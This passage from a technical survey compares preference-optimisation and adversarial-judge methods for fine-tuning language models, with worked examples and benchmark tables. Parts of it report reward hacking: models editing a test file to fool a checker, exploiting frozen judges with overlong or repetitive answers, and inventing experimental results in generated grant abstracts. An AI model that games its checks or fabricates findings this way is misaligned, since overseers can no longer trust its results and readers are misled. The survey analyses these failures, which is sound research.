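4. Fit g with the logistic loss, by minimising the average of log(1 + g) over preferred answers plus the average of log(1 + 1/g) over rejected ones.

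In the running example, suppose that annotators preferred half of the starting model's answers:

| Kind of answer | Preferred (ρ) | Rejected (q) | Starting model (π0) | q/ρ | ρ/π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 1.75 |
| Terse and correct | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.33 |

When training begins, π equals π0, so g is 1 for every answer and the loss is 1.386 nats. The loss falls to 0.954 nats when π reaches ρ.

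With t = 0.5, the loss on preferred answers is the SFT loss plus terms that training can't change. The loss on rejected answers measures how well 2π0 − π, the part of the starting model left over after removing π, fits them. Most other preference methods simply lower the probability of rejected answers, which doesn't guarantee a good fit to the preferred ones.

The ratio q/ρ is the weak point because it has no upper limit. If only 0.1% of preferred answers were wrong, the ratio for wrong answers would be about 500. Higuchi and Suzuki saw gradient spikes (sudden, very large updates) during training and stopped them by passing each example's loss through a log-sigmoid function, which flattens large values.

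Takahashi and colleagues note that this fix changes the objective, so the proof that training converges to ρ no longer applies. In the running example, the modified loss is lowest at 0.8/0.2/0 instead of 0.7/0.2/0.1. Here the change happens to eliminate wrong answers, but the theory doesn't guarantee that. Higuchi and Suzuki also left the KL penalty out of the gradient calculation, so in practice it doesn't hold the model near its starting point.

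### Relative density ratio optimization

Takahashi and colleagues avoid the unlimited ratio by dividing the preferred distribution by the mixture of preferred and rejected answers, instead of dividing the rejected distribution by the preferred one. Their method, Relative Density Ratio Optimization (RDRO), estimates

ρ/π0 = ρ / (αρ + (1 − α)q)

where α is the share of preferred answers, called t above. The model's estimate of this ratio is simply r = π/π0.

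The relative ratio for a kind of answer is its approval rate divided by the overall approval rate, α. In the example, annotators approved seven-eighths of the full answers, a third of the terse ones and a sixth of the wrong ones. Dividing by the overall rate of one-half gives ratios of 1.75, 0.67 and 0.33. No approval rate can exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1/α, which is 2 here.

Applying the logistic loss and writing π0 as the mixture gives a loss for each type of example:

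- Preferred: (1 + α) log(1 + r) − log r
- Rejected: (1 − α) log(1 + r)

With α = 0.5, preferred and rejected answers start with equal influence in opposite directions. The upward push on a preferred answer shrinks to zero as its probability doubles, then reverses. The downward push on a rejected answer fades as the answer becomes rare. An extreme ratio therefore can't make one example dominate an update, although large gradients can still arise elsewhere in the network. The limit on each answer is tight, because doubling the probability of a 300-token answer takes an average increase of only 0.23% per token.

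Small gradients alone are a poor sign of stability. In a training run with Llama 3 8B, RDRO produced larger gradients than stabilised DDRO but changed the probabilities of the training answers less.

### What consistency promises

The consistency proofs for DDRO and RDRO guarantee convergence to ρ as the data grow, and ρ is whatever the annotators marked as preferred.

In the example, annotators rejected five of every six wrong answers, but the rest still make up a tenth of the preferred set, and a perfectly trained model reproduces that share. A second round of labelling would reduce this error. If annotators judged the trained model's answers by the same standards, the new preferred set would be about 0.88/0.10/0.02. But terse answers would also become rarer, and the total variation distance from the intended distribution would rise from 0.20 to 0.30.

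Consistency also doesn't determine how much data is enough. Higuchi and Suzuki's error bound includes the factor (1 − t)²/(t²m²), where m is the smallest probability that ρ gives to any answer it can produce. In the example, m is 0.1 and the factor is 100. For a 100-token answer with an average probability of one-half per token, m is about 10⁻³⁰ and the factor is about 10⁶⁰, so the bound is useless for any realistic dataset.

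The corresponding factor for RDRO is 1/α, or 2 in the example, a theoretical improvement. But both bounds apply to the average squared difference between the probabilities that π and ρ give to whole answers. If no answer has a probability above 10⁻³⁰ under either distribution, that average is below 10⁻⁶⁰ even for a model that writes gibberish. So for long answers, the theorems show which distribution training moves toward, but not that a finished model is close to it.

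### What the derivations assume about the data

Both derivations assume that the starting model is a mixture of the preferred and rejected distributions. This holds if the developer samples answers from that model and annotators sort all of them. The published experiments didn't work this way. Higuchi and Suzuki trained four different models on the same fixed datasets, which can't be samples from all four. In one of these datasets, GPT-4 scored four answers per prompt. The best became the preferred answer, a random one became the rejected answer, and the rest were left out.

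Suppose another model wrote the answers in the running example, and the starting model's own distribution is 0.2/0.3/0.5. RDRO's loss is then lowest at about 0.46/0.28/0.26. The trained model answers wrongly 26% of the time, compared with 10% in the preferred data, and collecting more data doesn't fix this.

The methods also assume that annotators approve the same share of answers to every prompt, although hard prompts usually have lower approval rates. For example, the starting model might answer a prompt correctly a tenth of the time, and annotators might approve all the correct answers and no others. The preferred answers are then all correct, so the true relative ratio is 10. If the developer has set α to 0.5 for the whole dataset and the two kinds of example have equal weight, the loss is lowest when the model is correct only about a quarter of the time. With α set to 0.1 for this prompt,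 the loss would be lowest when the model is always correct.

Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest training a small model to estimate α for each prompt. In their tests, changing the single value of α made little difference to benchmark scores. This result is reassuring about average performance, but an average can hide poor results on hard prompts.

The requirement that both sets share one distribution of prompts is closely tied to the constant approval rate. If annotators approve fewer answers to hard prompts, those prompts become rarer in the preferred set and more common in the rejected set. The loss then mixes a difference between prompts with a difference between answers. Reweighting the prompts can correct this if the developer knows how the two sets differ. Collecting both kinds of answer for every prompt avoids the problem.

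### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, learns from pairs in which annotators chose a winner w over a loser l. Kim and colleagues show that DPO is also a form of logistic ratio estimation. The true ratio is the chance that annotators would choose the loser divided by the chance that they would choose the winner. The model's estimate is

R = [π(l)·π0(w) / (π(w)·π0(l))]^β

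and the loss is the average of log(1 + R). The target is therefore a model that satisfies

π(w)/π(l) = π0(w)/π0(l) × (odds that annotators choose w)^(1/β)

This target can be very different from ρ. Suppose annotators prefer a full answer to a wrong one with odds of 3 to 1, and the starting model gives full and wrong answers in a ratio of 4 to 3. The target ratio is 4 to 1 with β = 1, but about 79,000 to 1 with β = 0.1. At small β, DPO therefore trains the model to give the answer most annotators prefer almost every time, which removes errors that most annotators notice but reinforces errors they share.

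DPO also relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the model can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin. The three score differences would have to be equal and add up to zero, so each pair would be a tie.

Kim and colleagues' Bregman preference optimization (BPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with other members of the family. All versions have the same ideal target but weight pairs differently. Their preferred version, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), has a setting λ that increases the influence of pairs whose R is far from 1. At R = 1, a pair has a weight of 0.5 in both DPO and SBA. At R = 100, where the model strongly favours the answer that annotators rejected, the weight is 0.99 in DPO and 63 in SBA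 with λ = 0.2. The extra weight is warranted if the annotators were right, but a mislabelled pair can do much more damage than in DPO.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, extend the scheme to safety. Their method, Bregman Safety Optimization, subtracts a penalty C from the reward of any answer labelled unsafe. This multiplies R by e^C when the winner is safe and the loser unsafe. An earlier method, SafeDPO, turns out to be the logistic case. A very large C would rule out unsafe answers but makes training unstable, so the researchers edit the data first:

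- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the winner and loser.
- If both answers are unsafe, they drop the pair.

These rules depend on correct safety labels. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, independently. When both answers are really safe, the rules reverse about 5% of the pairs and teach the model to favour the less helpful answer. When both are really unsafe, nearly 10% of the pairs stay in the data, and each one rewards an unsafe answer. The weights make this worse because C = 30, the best setting tested, multiplies R by about 10¹³ for pairs labelled as having a safe winner and an unsafe loser. By the published formula, these pairs far outweigh the rest.

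Comparison data can have gaps even when every label is correct. If both answers to a prompt are unsafe, dropping the pair removes the prompt from the data, even though it may be the kind of request where an example of a safe reply would help the model most. Writing a safe reply is better than dropping the pair.

### Benchmark results

Takahashi and colleagues compared their method with DDRO and with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also learns from single labelled answers but relies on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. The table shows how often an automated judge preferred each model's answers to a baseline's on AlpacaEval, corrected for length. The UF-G dataset has one labelled answer per prompt. MIX-14K has a preferred and a rejected answer per prompt, which DPO used as pairs.

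| Method | UF-G, Qwen 3B | UF-G, Llama 8B | MIX-14K, Qwen 3B | MIX-14K, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 7.9% | 9.3% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| DDRO | 7.9% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 17.3% |
| RDRO | 8.9% | 17.3% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| DPO | not tested | not tested | 12.4% | 16.0% |

RDRO's clearest advantage was on UF-G with the Llama models. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Llama 8B trained on UF-G scored 70.1% with RDRO, 61.5% with DDRO and 19.0% with KTO. DPO was much better for the small Qwen models when pairs were available.

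Higuchi and Suzuki had found the opposite for KTO on AlpacaEval. With LLaMA 7B and UF-G, KTO won 66.4% of comparisons and DDRO 52.8%, though DDRO did better on school mathematics (9.9% against 5.9%). The two papers don't show which method is better, because their evaluations differed, which makes their absolute scores incomparable, and Takahashi and colleagues trained KTO with a tenth of the learning rate Higuchi and Suzuki had used. On a paired dataset, DDRO beat DPO on AlpacaEval for all four models, even though DDRO ignores which answers were paired.

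Kim and colleagues tested BPO by training Pythia 2.8B on conversations and having GPT-4 compare its replies with the preferred ones in the dataset. The SBA version won 57.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO, and its replies were more varied, with an entropy of 3.01 against 2.80. The KLIEP and least-squares versions won 48.5% and 50.5%, so most of the gain came from SBA's weighting rather than the Bregman framework itself. With Llama 3 8B, BPO reached 55.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO, the method BPO extended.

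Nguyen and colleagues report that their method was more helpful and safer than four alternatives, including SafeDPO, on models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Results got worse when C reached 40 or λ reached 0.6, so a developer would need to tune both.

These benchmarks measure quality or safety, whereas the consistency theorems are about matching ρ. To check the match, a developer should also compare the model's loss on held-out preferred answers before and after training.

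### When the two sets barely overlap

Ratio estimation works best when both sets contain similar examples. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) described the density-chasm problem: when two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly while estimating their ratio badly. If the classifier estimates a ratio of e¹⁰ (about 22,000) for an example from the numerator, the logistic loss is only about 0.00005. Raising the estimate to e²⁰ (about 485 million) can reduce the loss by no more than that, so training barely distinguishes between the two estimates.

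In one set of experiments, estimates tended to fail once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. One test used two bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other, and a classifier with a single adjustable parameter. Even with 10,000 samples, the classifier's estimate was far from correct, and reducing the error linearly took exponentially more samples.

Long answers can easily reach this range, because KL divergence adds up across tokens. An average of 0.1 nats per token comes to 30 nats over 300 tokens. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise grows even faster. If each token independently multiplies the average squared ratio by 1.05, 300 tokens multiply it by about 2.3 million. Where the denominator set has no examples, the estimator still returns a number, but only by extrapolating.

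This failure can look like success during training, because the classifier's accuracy approaches 100%, its loss approaches zero, and, as *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes, its weights practically stop updating. A simple test is to average the estimated ratio over fresh examples from the denominator's distribution. The average should be 1. In the running example, the average of q/ρ over preferred answers is 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 5, which is about 1. An average far from 1 means the estimates are wrong or the sample lacks the rare examples with very large ratios. The developer can also train a second classifier from a different random start and check whether the two give similar ratios for the same answers.

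Rhodes and colleagues address this by building a chain of intermediate datasets between the model and reference data, training a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiplying the resulting ratios. Each classifier then has a harder task and learns a more accurate ratio. For discrete data, they create each intermediate example by combining parts of two examples. Doing this with two written answers would often produce incoherent text, so the method suits images or sound better than long replies.

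Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, found another weakness in the chain. Each classifier is trained on only two neighbouring datasets, but the final estimate multiplies the ratios from all of them for the same example, which may look nothing like the data some of them were trained on. Their method instead uses one classifier, trained to identify which distribution an example came from among the two original ones and extra ones that overlap with both. Other methods, such as the one in *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025), replace the chain with a continuous path. The path usually requires computationally intensive numerical integration, which *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) reduces to a single step.

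Distance between the two distributions still limits how precise the estimate can be. Amalanshu and colleagues study the average log ratio over samples from a third distribution, such as users' real conversations. If the two original distributions are far apart, even someone who knows both perfectly can't guarantee a narrow confidence interval from few samples. With an average KL of 30 nats between them and 100 samples, a 99% interval that works for any third distribution will usually be at least 0.6 nats wide. Intermediate datasets help train the estimator but don't remove this limit.

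Relative ratios are another solution. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) shows that as two bell curves move apart, the ordinary ratio grows towards infinity while the relative ratio stays within its limit. RDRO can work even when the preferred and rejected answers don't overlap. The relative ratio is then 1/α for every preferred answer and 0 for every rejected one, and multiplying the starting model's probabilities by these values gives exactly ρ. But this works only if the starting model is a mixture of the two sets, because the frequencies of the preferred answers come entirely from π0.

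The relative ratio is more stable, but it makes large ordinary ratios hard to tell apart. With α = 0.5, ordinary preferred-to-rejected ratios of 100 and 10,000 become relative ratios of 1.98 and 1.9998. A developer who needs only to raise or lower an answer's probability loses little, but one who needs the ordinary ratio would have to estimate the relative ratio extremely precisely to recover it.

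## Rewarding answers that a trained judge takes for reference answers

The methods in the previous section estimate a density ratio from a fixed collection of answers, which the model's answers resemble less and less as training changes it. Another approach keeps re-estimating the ratio from the model's latest answers. A second model, called the judge or discriminator, learns to tell those answers from the reference answers. The original model then gets a higher reward for answers that the judge is more likely to classify as references.

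Ho and Ermon introduced this approach for control tasks in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). They drew on generative adversarial networks, which train a generator to produce data that a classifier can't distinguish from real data.

### The training loop

Bou and colleagues call their version Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt. It reasons in text first, but the judge never sees the reasoning.
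2. The judge reads a prompt with one answer and outputs a single token, A for "reference" or B for "generated". Training raises the probability of the correct letter.
3. Each generated answer earns a reward equal to the judge's probability of A. Answers in the wrong format earn 0.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earned more than the others for the same prompt, and lowers the rest.

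A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting version. The developer also skips some updates to the judge when the judge's recent accuracy is high (above 75% in most tasks). A judge that is almost always right gives every generated answer a reward close to 0, so the model can't learn which of its answers were better.

### What the best possible judge rewards

Suppose the judge trains on equal numbers of reference and generated answers, and let D be the probability it gives to "reference" for a particular answer. Its average log score on that answer is proportional to

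ρ log D + π log(1 − D)

The derivative with respect to D is ρ/D − π/(1 − D). Setting it to zero gives the best possible judge:

D = ρ / (ρ + π)

This is the formula for the quality filters' best score, except that π now changes during training. In the running example:

| Kind of answer | Reference (ρ) | Starting model (π0) | Reward at the start | Reward once π = ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
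| Terse and correct | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

At first, wrong answers get the lowest reward. Once the model matches the reference distribution, every answer gets a reward of 0.5, and the reward no longer pushes the model to change. If the model becomes more accurate than the reference writers, wrong answers get a higher reward than right ones. When only 1% of the model's answers are wrong, a wrong answer gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91.

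The reward therefore measures how under-represented an answer is, not how good it is. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) makes the same point about Ho and Ermon's method, whose learned rewards work for matching an expert but may not correspond to any true reward.

Damani and colleagues show that the model's average reward from the best possible judge is

½ − ¼ Σ (ρ − π)² / (ρ + π)

The sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is zero when the distributions match. The average in the example starts at 0.45 and can't rise above 0.5. If a developer trains the judge only on current answers and sees an average reward well above 0.5, the judge's training has lagged behind the model's.

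### Learning to calculate without a checker

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks with checkable answers, but used the checker only for evaluation. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, writing a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure (a SMILES string), and solving a puzzle called Countdown-Code. In this puzzle, the model edits a Python file to add an expression that uses each given number once and reaches a target. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a readable but incorrect Countdown-Code program gets 0.2.

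| Training signal | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Checker and judge | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Judge the same size as the model | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| Largest judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters respectively, and the largest judges had 4, 32 and 32 billion. On the first two tasks, the largest judge's lead over the checker was within the margin of error, and the judge-only runs were longer. The safest conclusion is that a large enough judge did about as well as a checker.

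On molecular formulas, the judge's rewards clearly worked better than the checker's. If all of a model's answers to a prompt are wrong, a checker gives them the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The judge gave higher scores to wrong answers that were closer to correct. It gave this partial credit because it was imperfect. The references contain no errors, so the best possible judge would give every wrong answer a score of 0.

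Supervised fine-tuning failed at multiplication because the references contain only final answers, so the model learned to state a product without working it out. It did much better than training against a judge on molecular formulas, where the model apparently needs less reasoning. Fine-tuning is also much simpler to run, so a developer should try it before training a judge.

The judges had more help than the title *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* suggests. A program computed the reference answers for multiplication, and GPT-5.5 wrote the reference solutions for Countdown-Code, which the researchers kept only if they passed an automatic check. For both tasks, the judge's instructions also described what makes a reference answer valid. The judge could therefore tell many generated answers from references by checking whether they were correct. Correctness would be a weaker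 clue if a tenth of the references were wrong.

### Why the judge has to keep learning

In the fourth task, Bou and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model for "a scientifically plausible research paper abstract" without naming a field. All 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical. When the model trained alongside a 14-billion-parameter judge, nearly all its abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first, then returned to about its original level.

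The researchers compared this with a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They showed it a generated abstract beside a real one, told it that the real abstracts were biomedical, and asked it to pick the real one. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. When the researchers separately asked Haiku to classify abstracts by field, it labeled few of the model's abstracts as biomedical.

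A frozen judge gives an answer the same reward however often the model repeats it, so the model can do best by repeating whatever scores highest. If the judge instead keeps training on the model's latest answers, it gives less reward to those the model overuses. For example, if one reference abstract in 1,000 is about oysters but 98% of the model's are, the best possible judge would give an oyster abstract a reward of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.98), or about 0.001.

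Bou and colleagues' two judges also differed in size, input (one abstract or two) and type of reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. Its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a small model to imitate a larger one using only the larger model's text. When the judge was trained on the small model's answers and then frozen, the small model began to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the judge kept training, the process stayed stable for thousands of steps.

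A judge trained on only the newest answers can lose its ability to detect older faults. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that switches from false answers to unhelpful refusals. False answers then disappear from the judge's training data, so the judge may no longer detect them by the time the model starts giving them again. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports a model that cycled through a fixed set of tricks in this way.

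The usual remedy is to mix older answers into the judge's training data. Ma and colleagues did this with half of each batch. Compared with using only new answers, it raised average scores on chat tests by 1 to 2 percentage points, and the judge's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times.

Training the judge on older answers also changes the target. If q is the distribution of all the generated answers the judge trains on, the best judge becomes ρ/(ρ + q). Suppose the model in the running example already matches ρ, but half of the judge's generated examples still come from the starting model. Then q is 0.55/0.25/0.20, and the three kinds of answer receive rewards of 0.56, 0.44 and 0.33. Further training pushes wrong answers below 10%, which is good, but it also makes terse answers rarer than they are in the references. The effect fades if the developer regularly discards the oldest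 answers.

### Grant abstracts without the research

For their final task, Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title alone. They trained it against a 235-billion-parameter judge, using about 20,000 real abstracts. Evaluators then saw a title with one real and one generated abstract and tried to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they picked the real one by mistake.

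| Writer | Five AI evaluators | Biomedical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4% | not tested |
| Model before RAL | at most 4% | 44% |
| Model after RAL | 35% | 55% |

The improvement against AI evaluators is clear. Against experts, the model even before RAL did better than the three leading models, and its rise from 44% to 55% could be chance, since the margin of error is about 9 points.

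The later abstracts include hypotheses based on preliminary findings, and experiments to test them. But the model had only a title, so it had no findings to report. In one abstract about acute kidney injury, it invented a result in which a treatment worked better in mice than bardoxolone methyl, a drug in clinical development. The real proposal with this title was about different particles, made from tellurium and caffeic acid.

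RAL trained the model to match the distribution of abstract texts given a title. Real abstracts often report preliminary results, so a convincing imitation must too. Suppose 80% of real abstracts report results and the model's abstracts never do. The best possible judge would then score an abstract without results at 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 0.17, and one with invented results at 1, the maximum. The judge has no access to laboratory records, so it can penalise an invented result only if the result is implausible.

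The model was told only to write a plausible abstract, so it did what the task required. The same training would be harmful for a tool that summarises real experiments. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the model and the judge the actual results. The judge could then identify generated abstracts by claims that are missing from those results, provided human authors rarely make such claims.

### Combining a judge with a checker

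Damani and colleagues keep the checker and use the judge for qualities the checker can't measure. Their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), multiplies the two rewards, so an answer that fails the check earns 0 and one that passes earns the judge's probability D. The only generated answers used to train the judge are ones that pass, so it can't rely on obvious errors to tell them from reference answers.

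They considered four ways to turn the judge's output into a reward. The table shows the value of each at the start of the running example, before the checker's result is applied.

| Judge reward | Full | Terse | Wrong | Answer 1,000 times as common in the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)) | 0.56 | −0.41 | −1.10 | 6.9 |
| −log(1 − D) | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 6.9 |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 1.32 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 31.6 |
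| D | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.999 |

The first option would give a correct but terse answer −0.41, so the model would score higher by failing the check, which gives 0. The second and third are always positive but have no upper limit, so one unusual answer can dominate an update. Damani and colleagues chose D because it always lies between 0 and 1.

Each reward formula corresponds to minimising a different divergence when the judge is optimal, but the choice also affects how smoothly training runs. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for new formulas. The best one outperformed the standard human-designed ones on simulated robots and simple video games that the search hadn't used.

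VARL's first test was fixing bugs in Python programs. Training on the checker alone taught a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the checker alone, but with small edits like those human programmers make.

For story writing, the checker was an AI model that compared each story with a human one. VARL raised the share of comparisons that the trained model's stories won from 2% to 22%. Training on the checker alone led to slightly more wins, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone and 30% were overwritten. VARL's stories were more varied and much closer to the mix found in human stories.

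The last test used Countdown-Code with a flawed checker, which the model could fool by editing the test file. A tenth of the reference answers included this cheat. After supervised fine-tuning, models trained with the checker alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. With VARL, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

This is better than exact matching would give, since a model that matched the references perfectly would cheat 10% of the time. One possible reason is that half of the judge's generated examples were a random sample of all earlier answers that passed the check. Cheating had risen briefly around step 30. If at least a fifth of the stored answers were cheats, the judge's generated examples would have contained at least as much cheating as the references, even after the model stopped cheating. The run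 lasted only about 117 updates, so it doesn't show whether cheating would return with longer training.

### Why a judge alone worked in one study and failed in the other

Damani and colleagues also trained models on the judge's reward without the checker. The bug-fixing model learned to make small edits, but its accuracy didn't improve. They conclude that edit size is easy to see in the references, whereas correctness is only implicit. Bou and colleagues' models, by contrast, did learn to calculate correctly when trained with judges.

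The type of task explains part of the difference. To use correctness as a clue, a bug-fixing judge must work out what a program does without running it, while a multiplication judge has only one number to check. But Damani and colleagues' judge-only version also made little progress on Countdown-Code, where Bou and colleagues succeeded, so other differences must matter too:

- **Training time:** Damani and colleagues' Countdown-Code run generated about 120,000 answers. Bou and colleagues' best judge overtook the checker after 4,000 updates, or about 2 million answers.
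- **Judge size:** Damani and colleagues used a judge the same size as the model. In Bou and colleagues' Countdown-Code runs, small judges stopped helping or made the model worse, while larger ones kept improving it.
- **References:** A tenth of Damani and colleagues' references cheated. Bou and colleagues removed every reference that cheated or gave a wrong answer.
- **Instructions:** Bou and colleagues told the judge the rules of the puzzle and whether each answer had changed the test file.

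Bou and colleagues varied judge size and training time, and both had large effects. Neither study tested how much the clean references or the judge's instructions contributed. A developer without a checker should therefore not expect Bou and colleagues' results from a small judge, a short run or unchecked references. If the developer can check some answers by hand, a small trial would show whether the judge scores correct answers higher.

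### Comparing answers in pairs

As the model improves, a judge that sees one answer at a time has less evidence for telling generated answers from reference answers. Cai and colleagues found that their single-answer judge ended up guessing, which made the reward noisy and training unstable. Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), instead shows the judge a reference answer and a generated answer to the same question, without labeling them. The judge reasons in text, then picks the answer it takes for the reference or declares a tie.

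The judge gets a reward of 1 for correctly picking the reference answer and a fixed reward, such as 0.55, for declaring a tie. With that value, it maximizes its expected reward by declaring a tie whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. The model gets 1 if the judge picks its answer and a smaller reward, such as 0.6, for a tie. When a question has one right answer, two identical answers should produce a tie, so RARO rewards the model for agreeing with the reference. The judge therefore works somewhat like a checker with an answer key, although when the answers differ it still has to work out which one is the reference.

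On a version of Countdown in which four numbers must make 24, RARO reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for training on a checker and 40.7% for supervised fine-tuning. It was further behind the checker on general mathematics:

| Model size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| 3 billion | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

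A proposed Countdown solution takes seconds to check, while checking an answer to a hard math problem can require solving the problem again. The results therefore fit the earlier suggestion that learned checkers help most when checking is easier than answering.

Removing any of four parts of the method lowered the smallest mathematics model's accuracy from 41.3%. It fell to 38.6% without ties, 36.9% when the judge saw single answers, 35.9% when the judge didn't reason first, and 35.4% without stored older answers. After training, using the judge to choose among 16 of the model's answers in a knockout tournament raised accuracy to 53.6%.

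RARO also improved poetry writing, a task that has no automatic checker. GPT-5 chose the 7-billion-parameter model's poems over expert ones 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for supervised fine-tuning. However, the rewards oscillated during training.

GAD trains its judge on pairs too, but the judge scores each answer separately and learns to score the larger model's answer higher. Ma and colleagues prove that the best such score is log(ρ/π) plus a constant for each prompt. Pairing therefore doesn't change what this kind of judge measures. In the running example, a full answer initially scores higher than a wrong one by log(1.75/0.33), or about 1.66, and the difference disappears once the model matches ρ.

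When GPT-5-Chat wrote the reference answers, GAD raised the average score that GPT-4o gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 50.0 to 52.1, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 50.6. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, less than the GAD-trained model, so the score doesn't measure how closely a model resembles GPT-5-Chat. On three other sets of prompts, fine-tuning left the score unchanged or lowered it, while GAD raised it by 1.3 to 1.7 points.

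Preparing the judge was essential. Ye and colleagues normally fine-tune the model on the reference answers for one pass through the data while the judge learns to tell the model's answers from the reference answers. When they skipped the judge's preparation for a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below supervised fine-tuning alone.

### The judge can match only what it sees

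Developers often show the judge a processed version of each answer, φ(y), instead of the full text. The best judge compares how often each value of φ occurs among the reference answers with how often it occurs among the model's answers. Two answers with the same φ always get the same reward, even if one is right and the other is wrong.

Having the judge read descriptions of an answer instead of its full text can help when the text contains distracting clues. When Damani and colleagues' judge read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, which made the length of the model's stories swing widely during training. They then had another AI model write short descriptions of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and gave the judge those instead. Training became more stable, and the stories won more comparisons.

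However, the AI model that writes the descriptions becomes part of the reward, so if its descriptions leave out plot holes, the judge can't penalise them. In Countdown-Code, Bou and colleagues showed the judge only the proposed expression and a note on whether the test file had changed. The note made cheating easy to detect, but only because the researchers already knew about that way to cheat.

Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT) compares features without training a judge at all. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, pass each text through a frozen copy of the starting model and use its internal activations as φ. They train the model to make its average φ for each prompt equal the references' average. The reward for a generated answer y′, given a reference answer y, is

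2φ(y′)·φ(y) − 2φ(y′)·(average φ of the other generated answers)

The first term rewards similarity to the reference, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other answers. If φ only identifies which kind of answer the model gave, the expected reward is 2(ρ − π), the form that Arabi and colleagues used for coin flips. In the running example, the expected reward starts at 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4 for the three kinds of answer and is zero for all three once the distributions match.

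Equal averages guarantee equal distributions only if the features are rich enough. If φ were just length, a model that always wrote 200 words would have the same average as references split evenly between 100 and 300 words. Jelassi and colleagues use activations from three depths of the network and hypothesise that these are nearly rich enough.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions:

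| Method | Correct on the first try | At least one of 16 tries correct | Loss on held-out references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Checker | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

EBFT matched the accuracy of training with a checker, without using one. It also predicted held-out references better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on that prediction loss. Most EBFT runs included a small amount of the fine-tuning loss, but EBFT beat fine-tuning on held-out references even without that loss. Giving the feature network random weights hurt results only slightly, and a larger feature network didn't help. Because the features never change, EBFT avoids the instability of a judge that changes during training, but it can't adapt if the model finds a flaw that the features don't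 capture.

### Judges that grade quality with a reference in hand

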